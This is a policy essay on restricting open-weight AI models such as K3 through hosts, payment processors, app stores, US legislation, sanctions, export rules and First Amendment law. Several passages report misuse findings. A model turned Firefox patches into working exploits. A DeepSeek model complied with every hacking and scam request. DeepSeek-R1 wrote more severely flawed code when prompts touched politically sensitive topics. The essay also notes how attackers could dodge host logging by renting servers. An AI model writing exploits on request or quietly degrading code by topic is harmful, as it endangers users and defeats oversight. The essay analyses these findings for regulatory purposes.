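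An attacker can also split work across several hosts so that each sees only part of it. OpenRouter could more easily notice this because it passes requests to many hosts, but customers can also go to those hosts directly.

Competition gives hosts little reason to be strict. If one of K3's hosts blocks too many legitimate requests, its customers can switch to another in minutes. A common legal standard would reduce the pressure to be lenient, at least among hosts in the same country.

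### Would a hosting ban reach attackers?

The case for barring American companies from hosting or using K3 is that most lawful American use would stop, even if the weights stayed on Hugging Face. The companies would obey, and few individuals could run the model themselves. The effect might also grow with time, since Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a larger share of the market for repetitive business tasks, the kind of use a ban would end.

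In a July statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that barring US businesses from using open models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would rather require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and he accepts that this would work only if it included China.

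His objection is convincing against a ban on using a model but weaker against a ban on hosting it, because criminals can buy access from legitimate businesses. Closing American hosts would deprive everyone, including criminals, of the cheapest and most convenient service, and would probably deter people who were merely curious.

A serious attacker has other choices, and the easiest is to rent a server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. $1,000 would rent Runpod's B300 server for almost 14 hours. That price would hardly deter someone who expects to profit from an attack.

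Banning hosts from offering a model could make some misuse harder to see, because attackers could run the model on rented servers, where no host logs their prompts or can stop them partway through. So requiring hosts to filter and keep records seems a better way to reduce misuse than forbidding them to offer the model, unless the model is so dangerous that even a brief period of easy access would be unacceptable.

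Users could also get around a ban through foreign hosts. Moonshot AI's own service is in China, and the deployment instructions for its K3 model cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Foreign hosts could still keep logs, but American investigators might never get them. The founder of Drupal, the web-publishing software, would block a model's release only if doing so greatly reduced a catastrophic danger and did not just move access to another country or channel (*Responsibility follows control*, dri.es). A ban limited to American hosts would have trouble meeting the second condition. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, likewise expects that sophisticated actors would get advanced capabilities anyway.

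Falling hardware needs also limit how long a ban could help. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming chip matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. By Raschka's measure, K3 was about three months behind the best closed models when its weights came out in late July 2026, so it roughly matched the best public models of late April. If Epoch's lag still holds, a model running on a single gaming chip should match K3's general ability sometime between late October 2026 and late April 2027.

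That estimate combines two different measures and relies on small models' scores, which are open to the usual doubts, so the true date could well be later. A gaming chip also does less work in a day than a rack of servers, which limits an attacker who wants to run hundreds of agents at once. Hosting controls may therefore restrict large-scale misuse for longer than they restrict access to a given level of ability.

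### Reach and misuse

A law-abiding company that lost its hosts would lose most of its audience and, under a licence like K3's, some of its income. The threat that hosts would refuse its model could make it run safety tests before release, as a hub's conditions could. Refusal would do less to prevent misuse, since anyone with the weights could still rent a server. Filters and logs at the hosts would help more, because they would restore some of the oversight the company gave up when it published the weights.

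An anonymous uploader has no contract with a host and may not care about revenue. If the uploader has altered a model as large as K3, hosts could keep it from nearly everyone who won't pay for a server by refusing to run it. This would reduce the model's reach much more than removing it from a model hub. The few people who do pay for a server are more likely to have a serious purpose, and some of those purposes will be criminal. Refusal by hosts has almost no effect on an altered model small enough to run on a laptop.

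A laboratory with a protective government would lose American business customers if American hosts refused to run its models. That could hurt Moonshot, which has sought revenue from the three largest American clouds, but Moonshot would keep its customers at home and in countries that did not join the ban. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 controls ineffective against a state that runs a model on its own infrastructure, and finds none adequate. Such a state could use the model for attacks without opening an account with a foreign host.

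## Payment processors and app stores

A company that sells access to an open model has to collect payments, and one that offers an app has to get the app onto customers' phones. In Western countries, most people pay online through Visa or Mastercard and get their apps from Apple or Google. These four companies rarely handle a model's weights, but they can make it hard to run a business based on the model.

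### Three banks behind most spam

The best-known evidence that payments can be a bottleneck comes from a study of spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected almost a billion links from spam over three months in 2010. They identified the sites selling medicines, herbal remedies, replica luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised.

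The figure is weighted by spam volume, so it does not measure the banks' share of sales. It is also based on the assumption that all sites in one sales network used the same bank, which the test orders confirmed with only two exceptions.

Other services were concentrated too. One registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had registered almost 40% of the advertised sites. But a seller could buy a new address for less than a dollar, while setting up a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks. Few banks would knowingly accept these sellers as customers.

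### How card rules reach a website

When someone pays a website by card, the website (the merchant) sends the card details and the price to its bank, the acquiring bank. That bank passes the request through the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank approves or refuses the payment, and the money usually moves about a day later. Many merchants use a payment processor, such as Stripe, to handle the technical side and often the dealings with the acquiring bank.

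The rules follow the same chain. Visa and Mastercard bind the banks by contract, and the banks and processors bind the merchants. According to Krebs on Security, a news site about cybercrime, these contracts forbid merchants from selling anything illegal in the buyer's country. If somebody complains, the network warns the merchant's bank that it may be fined, and does not need to contact the merchant. A change to the network's rules applies to every merchant that takes its cards. In June 2011, for example, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks to have $100 million in equity before they could sign up new high-risk web merchants.

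Banks have their own reason to be careful, because they owe the refunds if a merchant disappears. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that a low-risk merchant could pay less than 2% of its sales in fees. A high-risk merchant might pay 10% or more, and the payment provider commonly withheld another 10% of revenue for three to six months. At those rates, an inference host that took $1 million a month would pay at least $80,000 a month more as a high-risk merchant and have up to $600,000 withheld at a time. The rates are old, but a company facing similar ones might well change its content rules before a bank cut it off.

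App stores combine most of these roles in one company. Apple or Google writes the rules, reviews each app before release, usually takes a share of what users pay in the app, and can remove it later. Android users can install apps from elsewhere, which is much harder on an iPhone in most countries. On either phone, people can also use a service through its website.

A reviewer also sees the app but not necessarily the model behind it. If the model runs on the developer's server, the developer can replace it after approval without submitting a new version of the app.

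### What complaints to card networks achieved

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American issuing banks refuse payments to the banks that served spammers, but they could not test the idea. By 2012 brand owners had begun reporting sellers to the card networks, so McCoy and colleagues could measure the results. They looked at 233 merchant accounts that had gone out of use, 48 of them after a complaint, and checked what happened when someone next ordered from the same seller.

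| Next order after the account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

Complaints made sellers much more likely to need another bank, which could mean losing weeks of sales and any money the old bank was holding. But the complaints hardly changed the chance that sales stopped altogether.

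The campaign against pirated software worked better. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 had no further successful orders, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. These are small numbers, but people in the trade also wrote on Russian-language forums that all the programmes selling such software had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because it targeted every seller and reported each new account as it appeared.

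Those sellers wanted to make money, so they had little reason to continue once they could not take card payments. Losing card payments would not give someone who releases model weights for free the same reason to stop.

### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, during a dispute over card payments. In a post that October, Civitai (2025) said payment processors had told it in January that stricter moderation would not be enough and that it had to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments.

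In early May, Civitai tried to keep its payment processor by banning some types of adult content and tightening its rules on content depicting real people. The processor still gave notice that it would leave, and then left on 22 May, a day early and without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Within days, Civitai completely banned content depicting real people. 404 Media reported that Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners".

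So the wish to accept card payments again helped cause the mass deletion that followed. This is the closest payment companies have come to removing AI model weights from public view.

Even after the ban, the main site could not take card payments. Civitai sold annual memberships in advance, then tried gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, a drop of 53%. Some buyers may have left because of the new content rules rather than the loss of card payments.

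In October Civitai turned Civitai Green, previously a filtered view of its main site, into a separate site without sexual content, where customers could pay by card through Stripe. It also stopped letting people spend free credits on sexual images on either site, but they could still use those credits to train LoRAs, because Civitai counted training as safe for work. This condition, meant to satisfy payment companies, therefore restricted sexual images much more than the training of new models.

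Civitai changed the arrangement again in April 2026, moving mature content to a site called civitai.red that takes only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni (2026), a competitor advertising itself as an alternative. Civitai was still adding features to both sites in November, according to its changelog in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). A model's owner can now give it a different title, description and cover on each site. Civitai checks the civitai.com listing for mature content, but both listings lead to the same files.

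Like Civitai, the image-model sharing site Tensor.Art gave in to pressure. In July 2025 it said it was "temporarily" restricting models and tools for pornography or images of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. It blamed both card organisations and regulators.

### Steam and itch.io

Two video-game stores came under the same pressure that month. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve banned content on Steam, its store and the largest for PC games, that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It also removed some sexual games. Itch.io, a smaller store for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them.

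It was hard to establish who had made the decision, so a developer who wanted to appeal would have had trouble finding anyone who accepted responsibility. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction. Valve replied that Mastercard had not dealt with Valve directly, but that processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage Mastercard's brand.

Itch.io hid free games along with paid ones, even though nobody used a card to get them. It restored the free games to search about a week later while it kept negotiating over the rest. A processor can object to anything a business offers, including what it gives away, so a model hub's free downloads can also draw objections. Civitai partly blamed its own difficulties with processors on this, writing that "the very nature of open AI model sharing makes them nervous". Hugging Face also sells subscriptions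 and computing power, so a processor could make similar demands of it, though a company with many business customers could refuse more easily.

### Apps that undress people

A "nudify" app turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The developer can run an open image model on a rented server, so the app doesn't have to contain any weights. Both stores prohibit such apps. According to 9to5Mac, Google bans "apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if they are presented as jokes.

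In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 of these "nudify" apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reported that users had downloaded them more than 700 million times and spent over $117 million. That is about 17 cents per download, so most people probably paid nothing. These figures also include people who used the apps innocently. Apple had approved some of the apps for children as young as four.

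Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed or suspended several, according to People of Color in Tech (2026). Three months later the group published a second investigation, and Campaign for Accountability reported that the stores' search suggestions and advertisements were leading users to such apps. About 40% of the apps that came up in the group's searches could show women nude or scantily clad, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Apple then removed another 15 apps and contacted the developers of six more, according to Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026).

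Nobody seems to have published how many removed apps came back. The apps in the April investigation had 483 million downloads, fewer than those in January, but more revenue, at $122 million. The two lists were therefore probably different, and the first search may have missed some of the April apps. Either way, people could still find such apps by searching a store for "undress" after the first round of removals.

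Apple and Google could have typed in the same words. They may not have acted sooner because they share in the apps' revenue. UltraViolet (2026), an advocacy group, urged state attorneys general in May to take legal action against both companies for continuing to profit from these apps. Another possible reason is that a general photo-editing app may not "claim" to undress anyone, so a reviewer has to test it with the right photograph and request to find out that it can.

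In August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general (by the count in NAAG's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms*, 2025) wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about fake sexual images. The State Attorneys General (2025) asked how the companies found and cut off sellers of tools for making these images, and asked them to commit to doing more. They welcomed the action that some companies had already taken, and cited Civitai's loss of card payments as an example in a footnote.

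The letter was a request, and courts limit how far officials can press private companies to act against speech. Five of the six companies did not immediately respond when Payments Dive asked for comment.

### Germany and the DeepSeek app

The main attempt to use app stores against a general-purpose open-model developer concerned data protection, not sexual images. On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores or meet the legal conditions for sending users' personal data to China. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June the authority reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). The Act required the two companies to review the notice and decide what to do.

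The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such a notice is not binding and that it leaves Apple and Google to act almost as judges in a complicated data-protection dispute. An app could also be illegal in one EU country and legal in another.

The notice concerned DeepSeek's service, and the weights stayed available. DeepSeek published the weights of another model, V3.2, that December. The privacy complaint would not apply to a German company that ran a DeepSeek model on its own server, because its users' data would not go to China. Removing the app could therefore solve the problem the authority had identified, but it would not address a danger in the model itself.

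### Could the same rules cover dangerous capabilities?

Payment companies and app stores can act against commercial services built around a model, but they can affect the weights only by pressuring a model hub. In AI, they have acted mainly against sexual imagery, which banks already considered high-risk because of disputed charges and possible fines. A model that is good at hacking creates no comparable problem for a bank before it is used in an attack, and security companies will pay to use it.

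If the law banned selling access to a particular model, card networks could act under their existing contracts, which already prohibit illegal sales. An investigator could then copy the method of the spam studies by opening an account with an inference host, paying by card, and using secret test prompts to identify the model. The payment record would identify the host's bank, and the card network could warn that bank. Each test would probably cost only a few dollars, apart from the investigator's time.

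Judging by McCoy and colleagues' results, a host would often respond to a complaint by switching banks, so investigators would have to keep making test purchases. They would also miss hosts that serve large customers, who tend to pay by invoice or bank transfer.

The bigger weakness of payment restrictions is that serious misuse needs very few customers. Losing 53% of its buyers left Civitai in what it called "survival mode", but the same loss would not stop one remaining customer from using a model to attack a hospital's network. Someone planning such an attack also has more reason than most customers to find another way to pay.

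App stores are even less suited to controlling large models, since people automating a cyberattack are more likely to use an API than a phone app. Stores could do more about small models that run on the phone. If the weights come inside the app, Apple or Google has the file and could compare its fingerprint with those of banned models. A developer can avoid this check by having the app download the weights after installation.

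Without a specific law, a card network could write its own rule against "dangerous AI", but the rule would be a bad substitute for a law. A processor that earns a few hundred dollars a month from a small security firm has little reason to investigate whether the firm's work is legitimate. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a study of cutting off payments to sellers of counterfeits, warns that such programmes may hit lawful sites by accident or on purpose. Beebe (2022) argues in *Shut Up and Take My Money!* that financial companies' terms already affect sex workers more widely and immediately than state laws do.

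### Who needs to be paid

An anonymous uploader who gives a model away has no merchant account to lose, but the hub hosting it may have one. Civitai was willing to delete tens of thousands of uploads in the hope of getting card payments back. The uploader can still move to a hub that does not depend on card payments, or share the file directly.

Law-abiding companies are more exposed to payment cutoffs, especially start-ups that publish weights to attract customers to a paid service. A processor can cut off their income within days, much faster than a regulator could impose a fine. But a company could satisfy the processor by closing the paid service and leaving the weights online.

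A laboratory with a protective government would mostly lose business abroad. Moonshot could lose Western subscribers who pay by card, along with its iPhone and Android apps outside China, but it would keep access to Chinese payment services and Huawei's app store. American clouds that hosted K3 would bill their own customers and could pay Moonshot its share by bank transfer, so stopping that income would probably require government sanctions.

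## Laws that oblige intermediaries to refuse

Payment companies pushed Civitai into deleting models, though no law required them to. A government can go further and order a cloud provider, hub or host to refuse a model, if it has the legal power. In the United States, the argument over that power has mostly been about Chinese open models.

### Measures that officials dropped in 2025

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that the administration considered four such measures in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese models. The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host those models only if they guaranteed security and accepted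 liability for any breach. Commerce also circulated draft rules that used its powers over technology supply chains to target Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time K3 came out, and officials more worried about national security had gained influence.

After K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists other ideas that followed: a national emergency declaration, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and hostile congressional hearings. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, 179 AI companies urged the administration to leave open models alone, in a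 letter that did not mention China. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined them later.

The White House framework that followed in August invites companies to submit closed models for government review before release and expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the limits on Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the framework could help Chinese open-source companies. By September the administration was reportedly considering the hosting order again.

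The table shows how much the possible instruments differ.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Developers of advanced models | A planned release | Proposed in the MONITOR Act |
| Power to block a model | Developers of advanced models | An official finding of danger | Proposed in three bills |
| Hosting order | American hosts of Chinese models | Offering the model | Dropped in 2025, reportedly revived in September 2026 |
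| Entity List | Suppliers of US goods and technology | A listed recipient | In force; Z.ai is on it |
| Treasury sanctions | American people and companies | Dealings with a named company | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Supply-chain rules | American buyers, sellers and users | Technology from a foreign adversary | Used for antivirus software and cars; a draft for AI models dropped in 2025 |
| Procurement ban | Government bodies and contractors | A government device or contract | Some states bar DeepSeek from official devices |

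### A licence before publication

Three bills would let the government stop a dangerous model before its weights became public. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checking. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could then block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

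Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would require developers to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks by the day they deploy it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, the government's current practice is less voluntary than the August arrangement. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

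All these duties fall on developers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency powers but did not mention open weights, hubs or hosts. That would be a serious gap for foreign models, because an American laboratory that published without approval would have to pay the fines, while Moonshot could ignore them. To keep an unapproved Chinese model off American servers, Congress would also have to forbid hubs and hosts from offering it.

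The bills would also need a threshold that covers the right models. K3 may well have fallen below the one in the July version of FRONTIER, which defined a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so by the usual formula its main training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach that figure, nearly eleven times what DeepSeek used for V3. At the rate DeepSeek achieved per chip, K3's reported cluster would have taken about 170 days to perform that many operations.

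Another difficulty is that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, though its emergency powers would apply almost at once. If Congress enacted it on January 1, 2027, developers could publish without the new tests until July 2028.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California's AB 853, which puts a duty on hubs, would stay in force. But Senate negotiators were working on another text in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that this text would override state AI laws, and that it combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block models.

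### Liability for developers and hosts

Liability works through fear of lawsuits, so a government does not have to decide in advance which models are dangerous. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template bill that the campaign group Future of Life Institute wrote for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, much as they already don't when someone's blasting with explosives harms them.

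With open weights, it would be hard to show who caused the harm. Someone other than the developer might remove a model's safeguards and share it, and a person they never meet might then use it in an attack. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That description does not seem to cover an attack that a user deliberately ordered.

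The hosting order would make the intermediary liable, although no host can guarantee that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters has no hidden weakness. American clouds currently leave most of the risk with their customers. Microsoft, for example, states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

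Suppose a host makes $2 million a year from K3 and estimates a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $1 billion breach. Its expected loss is also $2 million a year, so a sensible host would drop the model. But a small host with $5 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $10,000 a year. Unless the order also required insurance, it would drive out the large clouds, which have the best monitoring, and leave the business to companies with little to lose.

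Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that its users provide, which probably protects a hub that stores a user's weights file. An inference host has a weaker claim to this protection because its own machines produce the answers. Congress could repeal the statute, but an executive order cannot.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes the opposite approach, a safe harbour for open weights, which would protect people from liability if they meet set conditions. If a law made safety tests one of the conditions, it could encourage American developers to run them without threatening every release. Chinese laboratories would have much less reason to run the tests, because American courts already struggle to collect from them.

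### What the Entity List can reach

The Entity List restricts exports to a listed organisation but does not directly restrict what that organisation sends to the United States, so listing a Chinese laboratory would not directly bar Americans from downloading its models. Axios nevertheless reported that listing the Chinese laboratories would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

Being on the US Entity List does not seem to have stopped other companies from using Z.ai's models. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. In July 2026, Hugging Face ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse a break-in after a closed American model had refused to help, according to Just Security. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have also built Z.ai's models into their products.

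A listing could still hinder a closer relationship. An American cloud provider that signed the agreement K3's licence requires might want to send Moonshot controlled software or technical advice. If Moonshot were listed, the provider would need an export licence to do so, and many lawyers would probably advise it not to go ahead.

Commerce has been adding names to the Entity List less often. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that it added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. In September 2025, Commerce extended the list's restrictions to companies that were at least half owned by listed ones, which covered an estimated 20,000 companies in China. China retaliated, and Commerce suspended the extension for a year after the two countries' leaders met in October.

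Treasury sanctions would bind far more intermediaries. When the Treasury blocks a foreign company, Americans generally may not do any business with it. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, Amazon could not sign the company's licence agreement or share revenue with it, card networks could not process its subscription payments, and Apple would have to remove its app.

### Supply-chain rules and the TikTok precedent

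The Commerce Department's programme for information and communications technology is the most direct route to a hosting ban. It covers technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, and it can apply to the American side of a transaction, including use of the technology. Just Security argues that Commerce could use it to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs.

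Commerce has used the programme against both a single company and a category of technology. In June 2024 it banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars, regardless of which company made it. A rule on models could likewise name one developer, such as Moonshot, or cover every Chinese model that failed certain tests.

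Neither precedent fits weights very well. People who already had Kaspersky's antivirus software were free to keep using it, but it soon lost much of its value because the company could no longer supply the constant updates it needed. A car has to enter the country through a port. K3 needs neither updates nor a port, so a similar ban would mainly affect new and visible services. The ban would also have to define how much an American company must change a Chinese model before the result counts as American.

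Sanctions and supply-chain rules usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. Since 1988 the law has exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, which leaves both kinds of rule open to legal challenge. When Commerce ordered app stores and hosting companies to stop serving TikTok in 2020, federal judges blocked the order, partly because of that exemption. A developer or hub would surely argue that it protects weights too. The argument is weaker for weights than for videos, because people don't view weights directly, but Commerce would still have to expect a lawsuit.

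In 2024, Congress passed an act on apps controlled by foreign adversaries that made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. The Supreme Court upheld the act in January 2025. Apple and Google removed the app as the deadline arrived, and restored it in February after the Trump administration assured them it would not enforce the penalties.

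That is good evidence that a clear duty on a few large American companies works within hours. It also shows how easily a president can suspend such a duty. The act covers apps rather than model weights, so Congress would need to pass another law to impose the same duty on Hugging Face.

### Procurement bans and official warnings

A government can refuse to buy a product without banning anyone else from using it. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. A wider ban could also cover contractors, who might find it easier to drop Chinese models everywhere than to keep two sets of software.

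Voluntary standards can become this kind of rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-171 as guidance for protecting sensitive government information, and the Pentagon later made it a condition of defence contracts. Just Security suggests that tests for prompt injection, back doors and political bias could likewise begin as something cloud customers ask for and later become a purchasing requirement.

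Advisories are not legally binding. In September, the security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, which came close to the warning that officials had abandoned the year before. But the accusation concerned how the companies had trained their models, so a bank would learn little from it about whether K3 is safe to run. A source familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that the measures actually under way were "slower and more durable" than a ban and consisted of procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

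### Why export rules stop at publication

American export rules apply to weights as well as machines, but they largely exempt information and software that anyone can obtain. The Export Administration Regulations treat technology as published, and therefore outside the rules, once it is publicly available with no restrictions on sharing it further, for example on an open website. The exemption lets scientists share results with foreign colleagues without applying for a licence each time, and it lets the government avoid a difficult constitutional question.

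The Biden administration's diffusion framework, which never took full effect, kept the exemption for published weights. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless a specific exception applied. Closed models less capable than the best open model would not have needed a licence. Each strong open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models that needed one.

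BIS could narrow the exemption, as it once did for encryption. For years, people who published encryption source code had to email the agency the code's web address. A similar rule for model weights would give officials a list of releases but would not prevent any.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". These controls are strongest where a laboratory still needs something it cannot download, such as chips or a data centre abroad. They also apply to weights that a developer has not published, and in June the Commerce Department used them to restrict foreign access to two closed Anthropic models. They are weakest at model hubs. For example, Hugging Face does not need an export licence to offer K3 worldwide,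 because Moonshot has already published it.

### Beijing's power over its own laboratories

An order from the Chinese government would do more to keep a future Kimi model private than any of the American measures, and it would not need to go through American intermediaries. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and, in his next point, for security and controllability. Webster takes this to mean that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because China already watches its internet closely and few people can run the best models privately. Cyberattacks on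 Chinese interests seem to him a more plausible trigger.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment limits what American officials can do to stop publication, and courts have extended it to computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system for exporting encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. The next year, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

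*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to a government that wants to restrict a hub. A magazine posted a program that broke DVD copy protection and linked to other sites that offered it. The court agreed that code was speech, but it upheld an order against both the posting and the links because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A rule against models that can carry out cyberattacks could rely on the same distinction.

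Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. A programmer writes code and another can read it, but nobody writes 2.8 trillion weights or understands them by reading them. However, researchers study weights to learn how models work, and the text a model produces looks very much like speech.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a rule that stops publication before it happens, and American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway.

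In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out the procedural protections that a film censorship law must include. The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must prove that the film is unprotected. A licensing law for weights could copy these rules, but it would be hard to decide what should happen if the regulator missed its deadline. If the developer could then publish unless a judge objected, a single delay could allow the permanent release of a dangerous model. If a missed deadline meant refusal, officials could block a harmless model by doing nothing.

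Foreign companies abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot cannot claim much protection, but Hugging Face and its American users do have those rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Someone who wanted to download K3 could make a similar argument if courts treated weights as speech.

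### When official pressure becomes unlawful

Officials who lack the power to ban a model may pressure intermediaries to refuse it. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site with an adult section. Both companies did so within days. In *Backpage v. Dart*, a federal appeals court found that the sheriff had probably violated the First Amendment by using the threat of government power to shut down a channel for speech, and ordered him to stop.

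The Supreme Court considered similar conduct in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to cut ties with gun groups and had offered one insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it complied. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to cut ties with it, but they may not threaten to punish companies that refuse.

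A public CAISI report on K3's weaknesses is therefore lawful persuasion, even if every American host drops the model after reading it. A banking regulator that hinted at tougher inspections for banks using K3 would be much closer to the coercion alleged in *Vullo*. Many of the measures under discussion in July fall between these two cases. A regulator's warning letter may contain no threat, but the company that receives it knows the same regulator will inspect it next year.

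Both cases concerned speech, so they would help a hub only if a court considered hosting weights to be speech too. Someone would also have to sue, and a cloud provider with large government contracts may prefer to remove a model quietly. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social-media users lacked standing because they could not connect the removal of their posts to particular officials. Someone whose model was removed from a hub could have the same difficulty.

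### Restricting models by origin or by test

The best argument for making American hosts refuse some Chinese models is that the hosts' customers can't easily judge the risk. Someone using a coding assistant may not know which model it runs on. CAISI asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, and it complied every time, while comparable American models refused nearly every request. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A rule for hosts could keep flawed models out of ordinary products. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends publishing test results first, because a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

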